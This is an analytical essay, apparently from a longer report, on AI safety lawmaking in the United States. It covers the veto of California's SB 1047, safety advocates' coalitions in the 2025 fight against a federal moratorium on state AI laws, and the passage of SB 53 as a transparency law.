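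The logic is sound, but how much it proves depends on how far these shares move on an ordinary day. If signing the bill would have cut a company's value by 3 percent, the veto should have raised its share price by about 1 percent. If the average of the four shares typically moves 1 percentage point relative to the market in a day (one standard deviation), the veto's effect would have to be about 2 points to be distinguishable from ordinary movement. The expected loss from signing would then have to be three times that, or 6 percent of the companies' value. The required loss would be 3 percent if the typical movement were half a point, and 12 percent if it were 2 points.

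For a company worth $1 trillion, 6 percent is $60 billion. A bill that cost the same company $1 billion would have moved its shares by about 0.03 percent, too little to detect. The test is therefore evidence against the most extreme predictions about large companies, but it can't distinguish a harmless bill from one that cost each of them a few billion dollars.

Alexander's comparison with Uber makes the test look more sensitive than it is. He noted that Uber's shares rose 35 percent after Californians voted to undo much of the state's crackdown on gig work. But that crackdown threatened the way Uber employed its drivers, which was the basis of its business. SB 1047 would mostly have required large developers to take precautions that many had already promised to take.

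The NASDAQ benchmark could also have hidden some of the effect. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet make up a large part of the index, so if the veto had lifted all three, the index would have risen with them. And 33 percent was the bettors' estimate of the bill's chances. If shareholders had put them at 10 percent, the damage would have needed to reach 20 percent of the companies' value to show up, even with a typical drift of 1 point.

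Most importantly, the companies with the most reason to worry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the startups that built on open models, were not publicly traded in 2024. Alexander answered that harm to startups would have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips, yet Nvidia rose by less than the index. That supports his argument a little, but small startups could suffer badly without visibly affecting Nvidia's sales. A rule that hurt small companies might also benefit large ones by removing competition, and the two effects could cancel out in the share prices.

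The test is still useful for Alexander's main argument. If the bill would have cost big companies little, compliance costs don't explain why they fought it so hard. Lovely suggested that they feared the precedent, because once voluntary promises became legal duties, legislators could add to them. If so, a cheaper bill would have met much the same resistance, provided it was binding.

### The case for asking for more

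Some people concluded that if opponents would fight any binding rule equally hard, the sponsors might as well have proposed a stronger one. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha run the Transparency Coalition, a group mainly concerned with training data. In *California SB 1047* (August 2024), they wrote that lobbyists had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They objected most to the state losing its power to sue over negligent practices before something went wrong, and compared this to holding an oil driller to account only after a spill. They feared that passing the weakened bill would let legislators believe they had dealt with AI. They overstated the loss, because the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm if a threat was imminent. That was one of the powers that still worried Anthropic.

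Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Under a reasonable care standard, somebody has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which is difficult when the science of AI safety is so young. Strict liability leaves the developer to work out which precautions are worthwhile, since it will pay if they fail. The Chamber of Commerce's complaint about liability "regardless of culpability" would have been accurate if the bill had imposed strict liability.

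Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the bill's authors were too reluctant to state the danger plainly. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalled advising them to be much more explicit that AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this would take strong, enforceable regulation. He thought politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had treated AI regulation as an attempt to burden or capture an ordinary young industry. He found that understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. He wrote that this mismatch looked "fishy" and that people notice it. The bill also included a duty of care and penalties, so annual reports are a poor summary of it, but even the full bill was mild compared with the danger Soares described.

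A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it. Soares conceded that each of them could fit the veto to what they already believed, so it favoured neither view.

He offered newer evidence from the reception of the book on extinction risk he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend admitted to being surprised, but pointed out bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for a law that powerful companies oppose. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had been willing to do so in public.

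The obvious reply to these proposals is that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and it is hard to name anyone who would have switched sides to support it. The companies and investors who lobbied Newsom would not have. In AIPI's *Poll* from early August, 69 percent of voters did want the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and only 17 percent preferred Anthropic's approach of holding companies liable afterwards. But those voters had no more reason to punish Newsom for a veto than the 62 percent who supported the milder bill.

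Soares later recalled expecting that his advice to write a blunter bill would lower its chances of passing but improve the public conversation about AI, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. That is a reasonable trade for someone who thinks SB 1047 would have done little to prevent extinction even if Newsom had signed it. But the sponsors thought the bill would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so for them the trade meant giving up some chance of a useful law.

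## The view that safety advocates needed allies outside their own community

Any future bill, strict or mild, would need more people willing to fight for it. Soon after the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people who worry that AI could cause human extinction should join a "popular front" for one big bill, now that their narrow bill on frontier models had failed. The big bill would keep SB 1047's contents and add rules to satisfy unions, actors, AI ethics groups and campaigners against disinformation.

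Dean Ball, who quoted the question in Hyperdimensional, thought some of the bill's supporters were threatening a kind of revenge. Scott Alexander described a similar reaction in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that supporters commonly said SB 1047 was a mild bill by moderates who liked Silicon Valley, and that next time socialists who disliked Silicon Valley would write a much worse one.

### What different alliances cost

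Wiblin was asking about a shared bill, in which each group includes its own demand and all of them campaign for the whole bill. SB 1047 was already a small example of this. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive co-sponsor, came up with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and Alexander wrote that someone had apparently made a deal to combine the group's wish list with the safety advocates' list.

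When partners put their demands in one bill, each has a reason to work for its passage. But each new demand brings its own opponents, and legislators can cut one partner's part while keeping another's. SB 53 kept the public computing plan but dropped liability for catastrophic harm and mandatory audits.

Groups can also keep their bills separate and endorse each other's. This lets safety advocates control the text of their bill, but their allies will work hardest on their own bills, and a governor can sign an ally's bill and veto the safety advocates' bill.

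A joint defence against a common threat is the form of alliance that needs the least agreement. The partners have no text to negotiate and can object for unrelated reasons, so nobody has to give up a demand. But the partner with the biggest audience largely decides what the public hears, and once the threat has passed, the partners may find they share no other goals.

### The allies SB 1047 already had

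The sponsors' list of supporters makes it hard to argue that the bill failed for lack of outside support. The list, reproduced in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, includes the state labour federation, unions of service workers, food workers and ironworkers, the National Organization for Women, ParentsTogether, the Latino Community Foundation and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) remarked on the odd alliances on both sides, with Elon Musk alongside unions and social justice groups, and Nancy Pelosi alongside the Trump-supporting investor Marc Andreessen.

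The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was among the most prominent of these allies, but it joined late. According to Variety, it stayed out of the fight while the bill was in the legislature and wrote to Newsom on 9 September 2024, less than three weeks before the veto. Its priority that year was a pair of bills on digital replicas, AI copies of a performer's voice or appearance. Newsom signed both at the union's Los Angeles headquarters. The Verge reported that more than 125 Hollywood figures then sent him a letter thanking him for those laws and asking him to sign SB 1047 too, which they said was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone.

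This shows that an ally's endorsement may help little when the ally has its own bill to pass. Newsom had just signed two bills the union had campaigned for, so he could refuse its third request without alienating it. Nothing in the public record shows that he reasoned this way, but SB 1047 seems to have been hurt less by a shortage of allies than by how few of them made it their top priority.

Alexander was more impressed by the left-wing press. He had expected the left to refuse any alliance with people like him, and was surprised when the socialist magazine Jacobin presented the fight as "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. Another socialist magazine, Current Affairs, called AI safety legislation a no-brainer. Its editor, Nathan Robinson, wrote that he used to dismiss most claims about AI as hype, until using the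 technology changed his mind.

Alexander thought the fight over SB 1047 had removed an obstacle to an alliance between safety advocates and socialists. Many socialists had suspected that talk of dangerous AI was a way of advertising it, and that safety advocates were working for the AI companies. This suspicion became harder to hold once they saw the advocates fight those companies. He also thought the two groups' worries had converged, since safety advocates now talked about bioterrorism and inequality as well as runaway superintelligence.

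The Jacobin article is weaker evidence than it looks, because its author, Garrison Lovely, belongs to effective altruism, the charitable movement from which many safety advocates come. Alexander admitted this, but thought it significant that Jacobin was willing to publish Lovely. It probably was, though sympathetic articles are much less help than members who will call a governor.

### Ball's objection and Alexander's reply

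SAG-AFTRA's support for the bill worried Ball. He wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some of them dismissed it altogether, and that they backed the bill because they would back anything that hurt AI. He considered safety advocates naturally pro-technology, pro-science and wary of heavy state intervention. He feared that if they joined the unions and the disinformation campaigners, they would become "just another generic left-wing cause", though he thought the alliance might well be the easiest way to win.

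Alexander partly agreed about the actors. He thought their union's letter to Newsom suggested it would support almost any bill against AI, although a later open letter focused more on extinction. But he denied that allies need to agree on much. He pointed out that the United States and its European allies worked with some unsavoury socialists to defeat the Nazis and remained capitalist democracies. He advised safety advocates to compare what Ball's side and the socialists were offering and take the better deal.

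The wartime comparison is a much better argument for a joint defence than for a shared bill. The Allies agreed that Germany had to lose but fell out over what should come next. Ball was worried about that later stage, when such an alliance would write laws. Alexander's advice to compare offers is sensible, but neither side had made an offer in October 2024.

SAG-AFTRA's later behaviour fits neither Ball's description nor the hopes of safety advocates. Fox News' *Hollywood union praises Trump's AI policy protections human creativity* reports that the union welcomed the Trump administration's national AI framework because the framework recognised the need to protect human creativity. A union that liked anything that hurt AI would be unlikely to praise a document meant to help the industry. SAG-AFTRA wants protection for its members' voices and faces, and will apparently praise anyone who offers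 it, so both safety advocates and their opponents can bargain with it.

### Encode's method

Encode, formerly Encode Justice, had recruited many of the actors. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, to campaign about AI in areas such as criminal justice, and began to worry about catastrophic risk only after ChatGPT appeared. She explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026 why Encode had stopped relying on a network of student volunteers (Qureshi 2026). They could get many people to call their member of Congress, but the calls seldom produced the political results she wanted. She was also uncomfortable claiming to speak for the public, because people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed.

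Encode now brings together groups that already have something at stake and lets them speak for themselves. They include parents who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, singers and actors who fear voice cloning, and conservatives who see AI as an attack on the human spirit. Encode doesn't ask them to adopt its views on extinction. One of Revanur's colleagues runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies, and she said the trust this builds is very useful when a bill's wording causes trouble. A partner who dislikes a line will phone to ask about it, and often ends up accepting it.

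Qureshi raised the concern with Revanur that such a mixed group can agree only on positions weak enough for every member to accept. She replied that Encode keeps "very clear internal bright lines" about what it will support. For example, when a partner wants Encode to back a child-safety bill, Nathan Calvin, now its general counsel, checks how the bill would affect free speech.

That limits what Encode will do for its allies. It is weaker evidence of how much safety Encode will give up to pass a law, and Encode's record on that is mixed. Encode accepted SB 53 without the audits that Revanur considered central to the original bill, but by her account it successfully insisted that the bill cover models that companies use only internally. In both cases the pressure came from industry, not from actors or parents, so Encode's allies don't seem to have diluted the bill, though they may not have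 cared enough about its details to try.

### The 2025 moratorium

The best test of a broad alliance came in spring 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have prevented states from enforcing most laws specifically about AI. The House passed the bill before many people noticed the provision, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said she had not known the provision was there.

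Senate Republicans were using a procedure that let them pass the bill by simple majority but allowed only budget matters, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he first proposed to bar states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, and later only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

The proposed federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws drew broad opposition. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. 260 state legislators (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) signed a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Artists objected to preemption, the displacement of state law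 by federal law, in the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). In a letter published by the AFL-CIO (2025), unions warned that states would be unable to protect workers. CalMatters (2025) also lists the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as opponents.

Safety advocates did much of the organising. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Encode and ARI were among the groups behind the legislators' letter. Encode and three child-safety and youth groups also led a letter from more than 140 organisations (Encode, 2025). This second letter dealt with eating disorders, scams against the elderly and deepfakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who cared about child safety and Nashville's musicians, hosted a copy of it on her website.

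On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn nearly settled, agreeing with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety online and on artists' voices and likenesses. That night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium* why the exemptions would probably fail. The exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The law Blackburn most wanted to save, Tennessee's ELVIS Act, protects recording artists from AI imitations. It falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate and deny it the exemption.

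On the Monday, advocacy groups sent Senate leaders the analysis by Arnold and Bullock, who worked at LawAI, a legal research group close to the safety community. The same day, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis urged listeners to stop what they called an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. Late that evening, Blackburn abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. Her amendment passed 99 to 1 at 4:24 the next morning (Senate Press Gallery, 2025), and even Cruz voted for it.

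The lopsided vote makes the alliance look stronger than it was. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays policy expert Neil Chilson's account that senators used the vote to save face once they knew the provision would fail. Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote no, was opposing every amendment on principle.

The real contest was much closer. The Senate's next vote, on wind and solar power, split 47 to 53 along party lines. If all 47 on the Democratic side wanted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans for a majority. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, so Blackburn was the fourth if there were no others.

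### How much credit safety advocates can claim

Republican staffers and conservative lobbyists told The Verge that the result was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. That averages 90 contacts per senator, far fewer than the calls that failed to persuade Newsom to sign SB 1047. But these contacts came from the kind of voters Republican senators depend on, just before a close vote. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* adds that Davis texted President Trump, urging him to stay neutral.

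Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives safety groups more credit, arguing that Blackburn might have kept the deal without their campaigning and LawAI's analysis. Its author had reason to think hard about the question, having complained less than 24 hours before the win that the safety movement lost every major policy fight.

These accounts are compatible, since LawAI gave Blackburn a reason to withdraw and the populist right made it politically risky not to. Safety advocates can fairly claim credit for much of the organising and the most useful piece of legal work, but they can't claim that senators were worried about catastrophe. Mowshowitz noted that hardly anyone except the podcaster Joe Rogan had mentioned it aloud, and that the important opposition came from Republicans who talked about big technology companies, children, copyright and bias against conservatives.

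Some critics of the industry reject the safety case outright. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that there is "no way to get to existential risks" from a statistical process applied to stored data. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, objects to building AI greater than the human mind because he thinks it is blasphemous. Ball was therefore wrong that a broad alliance would be left-wing, but closer to right in expecting general hostility to technology. Transformer called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety.

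Transformer also argued that a moratorium covering only rules like SB 1047's would probably have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this, since she was willing to sacrifice other state AI laws as long as she thought her own were safe. Some later evidence points the other way. In June 2026 two members of Congress circulated a draft that would have stopped states regulating the development of AI models for three years. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office, shows that many state legislators still objected, and Radio Free's *130 Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the service workers' union SEIU and consumer groups among the opponents. The alliance held together even though the draft no longer threatened the laws its members cared about most. Some members may have thought those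 laws were still at risk, however, because the groups' letter described the draft as a ban on state AI regulation in general.

### From blocking a measure to passing one

Four Republican senators could stop the moratorium, while a California law needs a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. Bannon's listeners and the governor of Arkansas were valuable in the moratorium fight but have no obvious influence over Gavin Newsom.

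Mowshowitz wrote that opponents of a terrible bill can honestly point to every fault in it, including faults they don't much care about, whereas people who want to pass a good bill have to explain what it is really for. One reader drew the opposite lesson, suggesting that the moratorium fight was a reason to add things other groups want and build a giant coalition, which is roughly Wiblin's omnibus bill. Amba Kak, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, described the difficulty with that approach, saying, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

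Some people have tried to reach broader agreement. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, about 90 activists, union representatives, religious leaders and conservative commentators met in New Orleans in January 2026, without knowing who else was coming, and produced a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". A declaration is much easier to agree on than a bill, because it doesn't have to settle which models are covered or who pays for harm.

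Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday worries about jobs and fairness could get catastrophic risk onto the agenda. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* is more doubtful, finding little in common among striking screenwriters, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, warned that advocates were "summoning spirits" they could not control.

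Two frontier safety laws passed within six months of the moratorium's defeat, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Revanur credits part of SB 53's success to the SB 1047 campaign, which had brought unions and actors together, prepared legislators and got Newsom's attention. Groups outside the safety community, including the Center for Digital Democracy and Tech Oversight California, also urged him to sign SB 53, according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill*. But unions and actors had backed SB 1047 too, and the more obvious difference is in the bills themselves. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) observed in *The State of State AI Law* that state sponsors had moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the SB 1047 controversy. Revanur accepts that the mood in Sacramento had already changed.

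The alliance that blocked the moratorium helped these laws indirectly. If the moratorium had survived, California would have had to weigh SB 53 against federal money, and the bill's opponents would have had a new argument for a veto. But the alliance also limits what safety advocates can now do. In *The Flood*, Leicht points out that most of its members would never accept federal preemption in return for a narrow law on AI safety. An advocate willing to accept preemption in exchange for a strong national law would have to break with the unions and child-safety groups that helped save the state laws.

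## Dropping liability for transparency in California's SB 53

On 9 July 2025, eight days after the Senate struck out the moratorium, Scott Wiener announced that he was turning a modest whistleblower bill, SB 53, into the successor to SB 1047. The new version would make the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents, but it would not make them pay for harm their models caused. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that Wiener ended a social media message about the bill with "No liability." Newsom signed it on 29 September. Dropping liability may explain why SB 53 became law when SB 1047 did not, but a good deal else had changed in the year between.

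### Two ways to make a developer careful

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause and lets them choose their precautions. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year on better security and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The spending would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. A developer that expected to pay for all the damage would buy the security, even if legislators had never thought to require it. If it expected to pay for only a tenth, the security would reduce its expected payments by just $5 million a year, so the developer probably wouldn't buy it.

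AI companies might well expect to pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause. Victims could struggle to prove what a model had contributed, and a big enough disaster would bankrupt the developer before it had paid everyone. SB 1047's reasonable care standard would have weakened the incentive further, since a careful company would have owed nothing.

A transparency law depends on employees, journalists, customers and officials comparing a company's published safety plan with what the company does. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow the plans they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't. But each company writes its own plan, so its legal risk depends on how specific its promises are. A company that promises outside testing of every new model breaks the law if it skips a test, while one that promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate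 can hardly break it. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the plan vague, and public pressure is needed to make it specific.

Wiener is counting on that pressure. On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, he said a developer could comply by publicly admitting that it had no safety policy at all, but that "there will be blowback" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the final bill described a stricter rule. Under that rule, the largest developers have to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, though neither reading requires the framework to be any good.

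There is some reason to doubt that developers who disclose little would face much blowback. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), produced by the governor's working group, cited a 2024 index on which the major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects once in use. Those companies still grew very fast. A legal duty to publish should make silence more conspicuous, but embarrassment alone had not produced much openness.

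Transparency can also make liability work better. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development. Senator Scott Wiener stressed in a press release that SB 53 imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI, but people can still bring ordinary negligence claims. A company whose policy was noticeably weaker than its competitors' would give plaintiffs evidence for those claims.

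Disclosure laws have their own legal weakness. Alan Rozenshtein reminded Wiener that the First Amendment limits what governments can force companies to say, and that courts are most tolerant of factual, uncontroversial disclosures. Wiener had run into this limit as a San Francisco supervisor, when he passed a law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks and the city had to repeal it because it was losing in court.

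### Evidence first, rules later

Thomas Woodside supported starting with transparency. He had worked on SB 1047 as a policy analyst at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Episode 70*, and by 2025 he was at the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53. He told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency requirements were "evidence-generating policy". Because "we don't really know what the harms are going to be", he argued, the first law should help people find out, and legislators could then write later laws to address the problems it revealed.

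The working group used the same phrase and borrowed a description of the underlying problem from an international report led by Yoshua Bengio. Legislators who act early may require precautions that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, it may come in the form of a catastrophe. In the meantime, they can require companies to report. If the reports show little evidence of danger, the state has imposed only some paperwork, and if they show a lot, opponents of stricter rules can no longer call the danger hypothetical. Woodside's approach directly answers the complaint that Newsom and Zoe Lofgren both made in 2024, that SB 1047 ran ahead of the evidence.

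Replacing liability with transparency works only if the law collects the right evidence and legislators act on it in time, which SB 53 does not require them to do.

The main objection to SB 53, set out in Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026), is that the law does not define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests, or stop a company from releasing a model that fails the tests the company chose. The article says SB 1047, by contrast, would have banned the release of models that failed "defined safety tests". This overstates what SB 1047 required, since it did not define the tests either, but left a court to judge whether a developer had been careful enough. SB 53 dropped this outside judgement, so a poor plan is legal as long as the company publishes and follows it.

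Some industry opponents of SB 53 also disliked its lack of standards. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quoted an analyst writing for a trade group, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". SB 1047, which the industry fought for much of 2024, would have penalised tangible harm.

### What Wiener said he had learned

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law, which "didn't fly", so SB 53 is a transparency law.

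He had expected SB 1047 to be a typical technology bill, with some opposition and bargaining. Instead, he said, everyone projected their hopes and fears onto it, and both supporters and opponents credited it with powers it didn't have. He found the fight "exceptionally painful" and lost some of his own supporters over it.

He rejected the charge that he had drafted SB 1047 in secret. In 2023, about six months before introducing it, he had published an outline and texted the link to venture capitalists and senior people in technology, including some he expected to dislike it. Hardly anyone replied. He then sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and some of them told him it looked reasonable. The bill drew very little discussion for three months after he introduced it, until a few large accounts on X attacked it.

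If this is accurate, it complicates a popular explanation of SB 53's success. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* credited "collaboration over confrontation" and quoted an invitation from Wiener's office asking companies to engage. But Wiener had invited them the first time too. More of them answered in 2025, probably because they knew by then that he could get a bill through the legislature. If so, the 2024 fight helped bring about the later collaboration, and a legislator who began with a friendly invitation might be met with silence, as Wiener was in 2023.

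Wiener also began with the two parts of SB 1047 he considered least controversial. He introduced SB 53 in early 2025 with whistleblower protections and the CalCompute public computing cluster, and said he would consider adding more once the governor's working group had reported. Some safety advocates were disappointed, but the Senate passed this version 37 to 0 in May, so the bill was halfway through the legislature before it contained anything that companies much wanted to fight. Dean Ball had advised advocates to take SB 1047's issues one at a time, and Wiener followed that advice until July.

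### What the governor's experts recommended

The working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and finished its report on 17 June. It declined to argue for or against any bill, but recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that whistleblowers get better protection, that outsiders evaluate models, and that the state collect incident reports. MultiState was surprised by how closely the draft matched the final version of SB 1047, especially since Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had opposed that bill.

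Much of the argument drew on history. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was dangerous while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming well, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and concluded that governments need to know what companies know and that someone independent has to check it.

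They said much less about liability. They called litigation "an inherently reactive and piecemeal process", but noted that lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to reveal their secrets, after decades of avoidable deaths. They also thought companies with good, independently verified safety practices could reduce their exposure to lawsuits. But they neither recommended a new liability rule nor advised against one.

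Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the July amendments as the working group's recommendations and as a way to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. This framing was very useful to Wiener as long as he left liability out, because the governor could not veto the bill without rejecting advice he had asked for, and companies that opposed it would be objecting to their own promises.

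SB 53 became stricter before it was weakened. A week after Wiener's announcement, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the working group had called for outside checks and that the bill had none. The committee compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to add annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee also had companies disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled, but didn't require them to have that ability. That requirement had been the most notorious part of SB 1047.

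### The August and September cuts

SB 53 then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills will go forward. It came out on 29 August in a weaker form, and amendments on 5 September weakened it again.

| Provision | Before the cuts | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
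| Annual revenue that brings the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | The developer must report it | The developer must report it only if it leads to death or injury |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | The developer publishes them | The state receives confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
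| False statements about catastrophic risk | Prohibited | Allowed if made reasonably and in good faith |
| Changes to which developers the law covers | The attorney general can make them | The Department of Technology can only recommend them |

Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave what he called technical assistance, and Wiener talked to the trade group TechNet. Nobody has taken credit for any particular cut. Wiener said shortly after the vote that he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff declined to explain them. It is therefore unclear which cuts Newsom's office wanted, or whether he would have signed the bill without them.

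Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another co-sponsor, defended the narrower whistleblower rules in a later San Francisco Public Press investigation. He said companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took the companies' worries seriously. The law now leaves out contractors, however, and they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety work such as red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

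Two of the Public Press's criticisms of SB 53 go too far. To be protected, a whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a critical risk, but the Public Press reported that the law mostly protects whistleblowers only after somebody has been hurt. The law's penalties are for breaking its rules, and bereaved families could still sue for damages, which weakens the Public Press's calculation that a $1 million penalty for a disaster killing 50 people comes to $20,000 a life.

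The smaller penalty probably made little difference to deterrence. The five companies that the Public Press expected the law to cover were together worth nearly $5.7 trillion, and $10 million would not have deterred them either. The other cuts matter more because they removed some of the evidence the law was supposed to generate, including reports of many near misses, which an early-warning system needs. Woodside himself explained that stolen weights are dangerous because whoever has them can train away a model's safeguards. Under the signed law, a developer does not have to tell the state about such a theft until somebody is hurt. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks, said a theft ought to be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities".

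The state still gets the confidential summaries about internal models, which could be valuable because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them. But outsiders cannot read the summaries, so advocates cannot easily use them to argue for the next law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) later argued that Congress should not simply copy California, quoting the working group's sentence about transparency being insufficient.

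### Who changed sides

Anthropic's position shifted the most, from lukewarm about SB 1047 to urging legislators to pass SB 53 in 2025. In a letter quoted in the Legislature's analysis, it mentioned the lessons of SB 1047 and praised disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued for binding rules in terms that safety advocates could have used. Without the law, it said, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, while the law would require all of them to keep disclosing.

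The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Their letter was much milder than the Chamber coalition's letter about SB 1047. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but asked for more, including 60 days to correct violations, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

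Ball, who had since worked on AI policy in the White House and left, told Transformer in early September that he was about 75 percent confident Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of that month. He doubted that disclosures about biological risk would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies, since most people worry about other things. But given the lack of leadership from Washington, he said, "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." This was modest praise, but Ball had been one of SB 1047's most persistent critics. Scott Alexander had doubted that there were opponents whom concessions could win over. Ball turned out to be one, although this concession was much larger than those Alexander had in mind.

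Other opponents kept objecting. Project Liberty quoted Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warning that the law "risks squeezing out startups", much as the firm had said of SB 1047. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," Nathan Calvin of Encode told Transformer. Dropping liability divided the opposition without ending it, and that division may have been enough for SB 53 to become law.

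### Whether dropping liability won the signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September by 57 votes to 7, and the Senate passed it the next day by 29 to 8. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and, by Alexander's figures, the Senate by 29 to 9. The new bill gained nine votes in the Assembly and none in the Senate, even though it dropped SB 1047's liability provisions and much else. Since the legislature was willing to pass either bill, dropping liability could have made the difference only by changing the mind of Newsom or of people he listened to.

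Wiener's remark that liability "didn't fly" is the most direct evidence that dropping it helped SB 53. He dealt with the governor's office over both bills and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Transformer's reporting also supports this. In 2024, opponents loudly warned that liability would ruin startups. In 2025, they complained about paperwork and trade secrets, mostly to Wiener's office, and attacked the bill less in public.

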